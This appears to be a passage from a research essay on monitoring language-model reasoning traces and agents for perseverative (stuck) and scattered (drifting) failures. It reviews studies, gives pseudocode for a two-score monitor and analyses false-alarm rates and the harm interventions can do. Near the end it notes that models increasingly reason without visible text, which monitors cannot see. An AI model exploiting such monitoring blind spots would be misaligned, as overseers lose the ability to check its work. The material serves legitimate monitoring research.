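Bogdan and colleagues measured the importance of each sentence in 20 traces by resampling, generating 100 continuations with the sentence and 100 without it. Sentences that received more attention from the most selective heads tended to have more effect on later sentences, but the rank correlation was only 0.22. When they blocked attention to a sentence, the effects correlated with those from resampling at 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Attention is therefore related to influence in reasoning models, but too weakly for a monitor to infer a sentence's influence from the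 attention it receives.

An attention weight measures how much a model takes from a token, not what the token supplies. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) separates the two by replacing a token's value vector while keeping the attention weights fixed, or by removing the attention while keeping the values. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.4.

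Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24%. This had no effect in two small models, had mixed effects in a third and may have done some harm in a fourth. They conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive". The models were not trained for long reasoning, and the researchers confirmed the increase only over short distances, so their conclusion may not apply to RADAR's realignment.

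The most relevant experiment put a model in a situation where it ought to stop. Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3.5-4B a command-line tool that always failed. After at least five attempts and a rise in uncertainty, they inserted one of five messages or none:

| Message | Attention to the message | Gave up on the task |
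|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 0.25 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 0.30 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 0.43 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 0.47 | 14% |
| The first-person reassurance with its words scrambled | 0.55 | 8% |

The scrambled message drew the most attention but had no effect. Santana and Vico conclude that attention followed unusual wording. A monitor that treated high attention to a correction as a sign that the model was changing course would have been most wrong about this message. The model's failure to change course resembles that of patients who know they are making an error and still repeat it.

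The study measured attention in only one layer of one small model. The messages also differed in content, since both reassuring ones said the model could stop and the technical ones didn't. This difference affects the comparison of remedies, but it doesn't explain why scrambled words got so much attention.

### Two meanings of attention

The four-step argument is appealing partly because the word "attention" is used for both people and models. A distracted person's attention is on the wrong thing, so it seems natural that a distracted model's attention weights will be on the wrong thing too, and that a perseverating model's weights will be stuck. *From Cognition to Computation* (2024) encourages this reading when it says that transformers apply "a form of selective attention" that echoes human concentration.

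Inferring distraction from a transformer's attention weights confuses two meanings of "attention". Psychological attention, on Lindsay's definition, draws on limited resources, so a tired person can have less of it. A transformer's attention weights add up to one in every head at every step, however badly the reasoning is going. Hundreds of heads also run at once, and one can put most of its weight on the prompt while another puts most on the last word. If engineers had called these numbers "mixing weights", few people would expect them to reveal distraction without evidence.

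In humans, failing to withdraw attention from a rule is only one possible cause of perseveration, so attention weights would not necessarily reveal perseveration even if they worked just like human attention.

### An experiment with both failures planted

Researchers could test whether attention weights distinguish perseverative from scattered failures by giving models four versions of each problem: one with a planted rule change, one with a planted distractor, one with both and one with neither. The theatre problem shows how this could work.

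The planted rule change would be a correction, inserted after the model has begun: an adult ticket costs £11, not £8. The planted distractor would be a sentence in the question saying that adult tickets cost £7 last week. Each mistake then leads to a different answer:

| Version | Correct answer | If the model keeps the £8 price after the correction | If the model uses last week's price |
|---|---|---|---|
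| Neither | 18 | – | – |
| Distractor only | 18 | – | 27 |
| Correction only | 9 | 18 | – |
| Both | 9 | 18 | 27 |

The answers show which mistake the model has made, as the unambiguous cards do in the Madrid test. A full study would need problems from several fields, some with changes of method as well as price. It should also include failures where a model drops a sound method without any distractor.

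The distractors have to be easy to mistake for the relevant information. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on a retrieval task stayed at 100% with dissimilar distractors but fell by about a third when one of fifty distractors was easy to confuse with the target. Last week's price is therefore a better distractor than the number of rows in the hall.

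The versions without a correction or distractor should contain neutral sentences of the same length in the same places. These sentences should be as unusual as the ones they replace, since Santana and Vico's results suggest that odd wording attracts attention by itself. Ye's method of copying a session at the point of change would help, because the corrected and uncorrected traces would share the same beginning.

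People or programs would label each failure from the answer and the text, without seeing the attention weights. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) counts how often a model mentions a distractor, and this count could serve as a second measure of distraction. A mention alone shouldn't count as a failure, because the model may mention last week's price to dismiss it.

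The crucial comparison is among traces from the version with both a correction and a distractor. For any one problem, these traces all start from the same prompt and receive the same correction, so a classifier can't use the input to tell them apart. It has to distinguish traces that end in 18 from traces that end in 27, using attention recorded before either answer appears. It should also distinguish both from correct traces, and work on new problems.

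With 100 failures of each kind, an AUC of 0.70 would have a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.77. Collecting that many failures would probably require weaker open-weight models or harder problems, because the best models rarely fail simple tests of rule changes. If the classifier had high accuracy across the four versions but an AUC near 0.5 in this version, that would mean it had learned to recognise the inputs.

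The study should also give the same task to classifiers that use only the length of the trace, its text or the next-token probabilities. If the text worked as well as the attention weights, an operator would have little reason to record the weights.

A final step would test whether the attention weights help cause the errors. Reducing attention to the old price should correct answers of 18 more often than answers of 27, and reducing attention to last week's price should do the reverse. Reducing attention to an unrelated sentence should correct neither. If both reductions corrected both errors equally well, attention would influence reasoning generally and be a poor guide to the type of failure.

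## What a monitor should measure and do

Attention weights may one day separate perseverative from scattered failures, but nobody has yet shown that they can. For now, a monitor should start from how the model responds to evidence, which is also how an examiner scores the card test. Most of the design follows from findings about people and models:

| Finding | Design choice |
|---|---|
| One patient, or one trace, can show both errors | Keep two scores and allow the label "both" |
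| Repetition is an error only if there was a reason to stop | Count a step as perseverative only after evidence against the approach |
| Changing course is often sensible | Count a departure as scattered only if the evidence favoured the approach |
| Even an ideal card sorter often tries a wrong rule after hearing "wrong" | Don't count a new attempt as an error, even if it fails |
| People who hear "wrong" more often have more chances to perseverate | Divide each error count by the chances to make that error |
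| The same score can have several causes | Use more than one signal and allow the label "unclear" |

A single "degraded" score would lose the information the monitor needs to choose a remedy. It would also hide any rise in scattered errors when a developer encourages a model to switch approaches more readily.

### A procedure with two scores

The monitor divides the trace into steps, assigns each step to an approach and records the latest evidence for or against each approach. Evidence against an approach can be a contradiction, a failed check, an impossible result or a tool error. Evidence for it can be a passed check, either within the trace or by something outside the model, such as a calculator combined with a second model that evaluates whether the step helps. The second model is needed because a step can be arithmetically correct without helping to solve the problem. For example, "40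 people in 10 rows is 4 to a row" is true, but it doesn't help if the problem is to find the number of adult tickets.

```
status = UNKNOWN for every approach
persev = persev_chances = 0
scatter = scatter_chances = 0
current = approach of the first step

for each step:
    new = approach of this step

    if status[current] == AGAINST or status[new] == AGAINST:
        persev_chances += 1
        if status[new] == AGAINST and the step tests nothing new:
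            persev += 1

    if status[current] == FOR:
        scatter_chances += 1
        if new != current and current is unfinished:
            scatter += 1

    if the step gives evidence about new:
        status[new] = FOR or AGAINST
    current = new

label = "both"              if persev > 0 and scatter > 0
        "perseverative"     if only persev > 0
        "scattered"         if only scatter > 0
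        "unclear"           if there were no chances of either kind
        "no failure found"  otherwise
```

A model that leaves a refuted approach for an untried one adds to neither error count, so orderly search is not penalized. The condition that a step "tests nothing new" keeps a first recheck from being counted as an error, since that recheck might reveal a mistake.

Here is the procedure on the two theatre traces:

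| Step | Evidence on the current approach | Chance of | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal-split trace** | | | |
| Gets 19.54 from 13a = 254 | None yet | – | – |
| Redoes the division | Against: 19.54 isn't a whole number | Perseveration | No, it might find a slip |
| Rounds to 20 and checks the takings | Against: 19.54 again | Perseveration | No, the check is new |
| Goes back to 13a = 254 | Against: £260 instead of £254 | Perseveration | Yes |
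| Answers 20 | Against | Perseveration | Yes |
| **Seating trace** | | | |
| Gets £200 for 40 child tickets | None yet | – | – |
| Finds that £54 remains | For | Scatter | No |
| Notes that each adult ticket adds £3 | For | Scatter | No |
| Turns to the 10 rows | For | Scatter | Yes |
| Guesses 2 adults to a row and answers 20 | None | – | – |

The equal-split trace has two perseverative errors in four chances, and the seating trace has one scattered error in three chances, so they get different labels. In both traces, an alarm on the first error would come before the answer. In long traces, a monitor should probably wait for more than one error, because a single error is weak evidence.

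The label for the equal-split trace is more secure than the one for the seating trace, because the model writes down the failed check. In the seating trace, only the outside judge confirms the first method. Without a judge, the method's status would stay unknown and the label would be "unclear". Monitors will therefore tend to be better at detecting perseverative failures than scattered ones.

The judge can also be wrong. The judges in Wang and colleagues' study of premature switching accepted 18% of thoughts known to be wrong, so a monitor with such a judge would sometimes label a sensible departure from a wrong thought as scattered. People may disagree about where one approach ends and another begins. Before relying on the scores, a developer should have several people label the same traces and measure how often they agree.

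### Which signals to combine

The text of a trace best shows what approach the model is taking and what evidence it has seen. But reading every step with a second model takes a lot of compute, and the text may give no warning before a failure. An operator can record token probabilities and internal signals with less compute, and these can give earlier warning, but they are ambiguous.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues divided 100 traces from a small Llama model by when instability in the token probabilities peaked. The model answered correctly in 46% of traces with a peak in the first quarter, compared with 2 of the 14 traces (14%) with a peak in the second half. The second group is small, but an alarm at every early peak would still interrupt many traces that were going to succeed. The signal also misses errors that a model makes without becoming unstable. On a logical reasoning test where most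 errors were of this kind, higher instability tended to go with correct answers.

Hidden states have a similar problem, since Duan and colleagues' loop detector raised false alarms on at least 24% of normal traces. It makes sense for a monitor to use these signals to choose when to examine the text closely, then base its label on the text. If a signal suggests trouble but the text shows neither perseverative nor scattered reasoning, the monitor should report "unclear" and keep watching.

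### Stuck detectors in agent software

Developers of AI agents already use monitors for one of the two failures. Each tool call an agent makes returns a result or an error, so the environment provides some of the feedback that a reasoning trace lacks.

The crudest safeguard is a step limit, which stops a long productive run just as it stops a loop. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) reports that the agent framework LangGraph stops after 25 steps by default, while another, OpenHands, uses fixed rules to look for five patterns of stagnation.

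Other detectors count repeated calls. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that inserts a reminder after five identical calls in a row, whatever they return. This could interrupt an agent that is sensibly checking whether a slow job has finished. The detector in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) triggers when a repeated command fails in the same way, then prompts the model to take a different action. This trigger is closer to the clinical definition because it requires evidence that the command isn't working.

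*DeLoop* (2026) counts a repeated call as a loop only if it returns the same result. In its example, an agent searches for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it has found, so it gets the same coordinates each time. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) compares the state of the task as well as the action, since a repeated action can be useful once the state has changed. The comparison has to leave out the step number and the growing history, because these change even in a loop and would make every state look new.

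Exact matching avoids flagging useful repetition but misses an agent that tries the same failed idea with slightly different commands. Two systems address this by adding a model's judgement to a rule. *CANDID* (2026) treats nearby clicks by a computer-use agent as the same action, then requires a model to confirm that the agent is stuck. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) gives a model judge the agent's last 24 actions and asks whether it is repeating the same kind of edit, test or failure. The judge is instructed not to flag an agent that shows any sign of progress, including new hypotheses, which is a practical way to avoid punishing orderly search.

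None of these rules detects scattered failure, because an agent that abandons a working plan may never repeat a call. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift from the goal is harder to detect than repetition because it builds up gradually from actions that each look plausible. A monitor therefore has to compare each step with the original task as well as with the previous step.

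### The Cognitive Companion

Khan and Khan's Cognitive Companion, from April 2026, tries to detect both kinds of failure. It classifies an agent as on track, looping, drifting or stuck. One version uses a language model to choose the label and write guidance for the agent. The other uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes the agent's hidden states as input. For the probe, Khan and Khan merged looping, drifting and stuck into one label, "degraded", because they had so little training data.

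That data consisted of 35 examples, 10 of them degraded, labelled by the language-model version. The probe reached an AUROC (the same measure as the AUC used earlier) of 0.840 in cross-validation, where each example is scored by a classifier trained without it. With so few examples, the 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 1. The figure is probably also too high, because the researchers used this same score to pick the best of four layers. A second round of data collection produced only 3 degraded examples, too few to calculate a valid AUROC.

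The Companion's best-known result, a 52% to 62% reduction in repetition on loop-prone tasks, comes from the language-model version, in two sessions on a single task about the liar paradox. When Khan and Khan tested six tasks, that version's average effect on repetition was close to zero. These are the effects on the quality of the answers, as differences from the agent working alone, measured in standard deviations:

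| Task | Type | Language-model version | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | Loop-prone | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | Loop-prone | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Startup design | Drift-prone | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Consciousness | Drift-prone | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Database decision | Structured | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | Structured | +0.77 | +0.73 |

Khan and Khan conclude that companions help on loop-prone and open-ended tasks and have neutral or negative effects on structured ones. The table gives little support for this. Results got worse on one loop-prone task and better on one structured task with both versions. Some of their averages by task type also don't match the table. For structured tasks, they report −0.29 for the language-model version and 0.00 for the probe, but the figures in the table average −0.03 and +0.37.

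Each condition had only three runs, so most of these effects could be noise. The agent's own model also scored the answers. In some experiments the companion never intervened, yet the answers were as good as or better than the baseline, which suggests that the scores vary a good deal by chance. Khan and Khan describe the work as a feasibility study, and it shows that a probe can run alongside an agent with almost no overhead.

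The merged label would be a problem even with much more data, because it doesn't indicate whether the agent should try a new approach or return to its old one.

### How many alarms are right

The value of an alarm depends on how common the failure is. Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 90%, so it catches 90% of failures, and a specificity of 90%, so it stays silent on 90% of sound traces. If 2% of 10,000 traces fail, there are 200 failures and the monitor catches 180. It also raises 980 false alarms on the 9,800 sound traces, so only 180 of its 1,160 alarms are right. In general, if $p$ is the share of traces that fail:

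$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

| Traces that fail | Right alarms per 10,000 traces | All alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 27 | 1,024 | 3% |
| 2% | 180 | 1,160 | 16% |
| 12.4% | 1,116 | 1,992 | 56% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 3,400 | 79% |

The rates in the table are realistic. Even on LoopBench, Claude Opus 4.1 produced statement loops on only about 0.3% of problems. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted how often agents made an identical tool call at least three turns running. One model did so in 12.4% of samples and another in 28.9%. The same monitor could therefore be useful with one model and raise mostly false alarms with another. This problem wouldn't show up on a test set where half the traces are failures, because 90% of the alarms would be right.

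At a failure rate of 2%, a monitor that caught 90% of failures would need a specificity of about 98% for half its alarms to be right. A second check can also raise the share of alarms that are right. If a judge as accurate as the original monitor reviewed the 1,160 alarms and made independent mistakes, it would keep 162 of the right ones and 98 of the wrong ones. Then 62% of the remaining alarms would be right, but the system would catch only 81% of failures. This is a good argument for the two-stage design in *CANDID* and *TokenEconomizer*, although a rule and a judge that look at the same actions may well make the same mistakes.

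A monitor that uses two scores also has two chances to raise a false alarm. If each score had a specificity of 90% and their errors were independent, 19% of sound traces would trigger at least one false alarm. Each score therefore needs a stricter threshold than it would if used alone.

### Remedies for perseverative failure

A restart makes sense when a model keeps returning to refuted work, because that work stays in the context and may influence whatever the model writes next. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, tested where to restart. They studied traces in which a model made an early wrong commitment and later checking failed to undo it. They cut the traces at different points, let the model continue, and recorded how often it reached the right answer:

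| Model size (parameters) | Cut before the wrong commitment | Cut at a later self-check | Cut at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| 8 billion | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| 20 billion | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Cutting the trace before the commitment worked best for every model, though more than four in five restarts still failed. This is good evidence that a monitor should remove the refuted work rather than ask for one more check, which leaves that work in place. In the equal-split trace, the monitor would have to go back to the question, because the bad equation is the first thing the model wrote.

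The full system, TAAR, predicts where the wrong commitment occurred and how likely the model is to recover. It leaves the trace alone if recovery seems likely. Otherwise it restarts, and in severe cases it also raises the temperature or asks the model to derive everything again. Compared with the average of four ordinary attempts, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 4.6 for the 8-billion one and 1.5 for the 20-billion one, but fell by 1.4 for the 120-billion one. Restarts may therefore do little for strong models. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that going back helps if several paths are plausible and the model chose too early, and otherwise mainly adds computation.

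A milder remedy is to make the model consider an alternative. Zhu and colleagues' GUARD compares three continuations, one unchanged, one beginning "Wait," and one beginning "Let me reconsider:". Removing the unchanged one reduced average accuracy by 5.5 points, more than removing either of the others did. A monitor that proposes a new approach should therefore let the model keep its old one if that still looks better.

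*CANDID* is stricter. Once it detects a loop, it blocks actions that would repeat the pattern and prevents the agent from declaring the task finished. The second rule would be harmful on an impossible task, where the agent should stop. Operators can also try attention realignment, but Zhang and colleagues tested it only on loops they had provoked, because spontaneous ones were too rare to collect in quantity.

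### Remedies for scattered failure

When a model abandons a promising approach, the obvious remedy is to return it to that approach. *SmartSwitch* detects words such as "Alternatively" and uses a separate model to score the preceding approach. If the score is high, it deletes the new line of thought and adds a prompt to explore the old one further. In the seating trace, this would return the model to "Each adult ticket adds 3", where one division would give the answer.

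On the 2024 AIME problems, SmartSwitch raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28.9% to 40.0%. A penalty on all switching reached only 31.3%, and a general prompt to think more deeply reached 29.0%. This supports judging the abandoned approach before intervening. But the gains may be less certain than they look, because the paper describes every score as an average over 32 responses per problem, yet all ten SmartSwitch scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME sets match a whole number of correct answers out of 30. That would be very unlikely for averages but is what single runs would produce. In a single run, an 11-point gain is only three or four problems.

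A monitor can respond to drift by restating the goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents took over a task from a weaker model, under pressure to abandon the goal of maximising profit. Stating the goal more explicitly at the start reduced drift in some model families but not in others. Because that statement was there from the beginning, the result is only indirect evidence that repeating the goal helps after drift has begun.

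Drift may need more than one remedy. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) removed only an agent's record of its commitments. The agent then abandoned its plan at almost every step, but a second failure, which the paper calls binding drift, didn't appear. Moving the binding work into ordinary code eliminated binding drift. The agent didn't complete its task in any condition, so the experiment separates the two failures but doesn't show that either repair is useful.

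Removing irrelevant context might also help, but *Back to the Question* tested something similar only with distractors the researchers had planted. A monitor that misjudged relevance could delete a fact the model needed.

These are reasonable first responses to each label:

| Label | Response |
|---|---|
| Perseverative | Go back to before the refuted approach, say why it failed and ask for another |
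| Scattered | Go back to the abandoned approach, restate the goal and ask the model to finish |
| Both | Go back to the last step with evidence in its favour, and rule out the refuted approach |
| Unclear | Keep watching |

### The harm an intervention can do

An accurate monitor can still make a system worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that require several facts, this cut one model's success rate from 64% to about 38% but hardly changed another's.

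A third model's success rate fell from 57% to 51% when the critic interrupted it, and to 49% when it was interrupted at random steps at the same rate. Most of the harm therefore came from being interrupted at all, so better detection would not have solved the problem. Nearly all of the harm occurred in the agent's first two steps, when it would otherwise have answered correctly straight away.

Vasudev and colleagues give a simple condition for when to intervene. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those failures that it rescues, and $d$ the share of successes that it spoils. The success rate changes by

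$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

so intervention helps only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

In a trial of 50 simulated household tasks, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, so intervention would help only if more than 82% of tasks failed without it. About 89% did. In the full test, the best intervention raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. If flagged traces had the same values of $r$ and $d$, acting on a monitor's alarms would do more harm than good even if 79% of them were right.

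Khan and Khan assume in their design that missing a failure is worse than interrupting sound work. For agents that usually succeed, these results suggest the opposite. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial of about 50 tasks before deployment and no interventions in the first two steps. When interventions spoil more than they rescue, they suggest running the agent twice and choosing the better result. In their tests, always choosing correctly would have added 7 to 11 points, compared with 4 to 8 for a perfect critic that intervened.

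The critic gave the same response to every predicted failure, so the study measures the harm of needless interruption but not the harm of treating one kind of failure with the remedy for the other. The closest evidence on that comes from *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), which tests whether models think too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones. Methods that reduced the first problem often made the second worse. But those methods change how a model reasons in general, whereas a monitor acts on one trace.

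A direct test would be to take traces that people had labelled perseverative or scattered and randomly assign each to the matching remedy, the opposite remedy or no remedy. If the matching remedy did no better than the opposite one, separate scores for perseveration and scatter would have little practical advantage over a single score.

### What a monitor cannot see

Even an operator may be unable to record attention weights, because some designs don't have them in the ordinary sense. Mamba, for example, replaces attention with a running summary that it updates at each token. Models that mix such layers with ordinary attention have attention weights in only some layers, so a measure like PAS would describe only part of their computation.

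Token probabilities are often incomplete too. Thoria and colleagues could get only the top 20 at each position from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none from Claude models at the time. Omitting the unlikely tokens makes average entropy less reliable but doesn't affect the probability of the top token.

A model's written reasoning is also becoming a weaker source of evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A model could then abandon a sound approach or keep a bad one without any sign of it in the text.

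Customers who run an agent's tools on their own machines see every call and result, even if the provider hides the reasoning, so they can apply the two scores to the agent's actions. They could detect when the agent repeats a call after a failure or abandons a tool that was working, but they would miss any failure that happened entirely between two calls.
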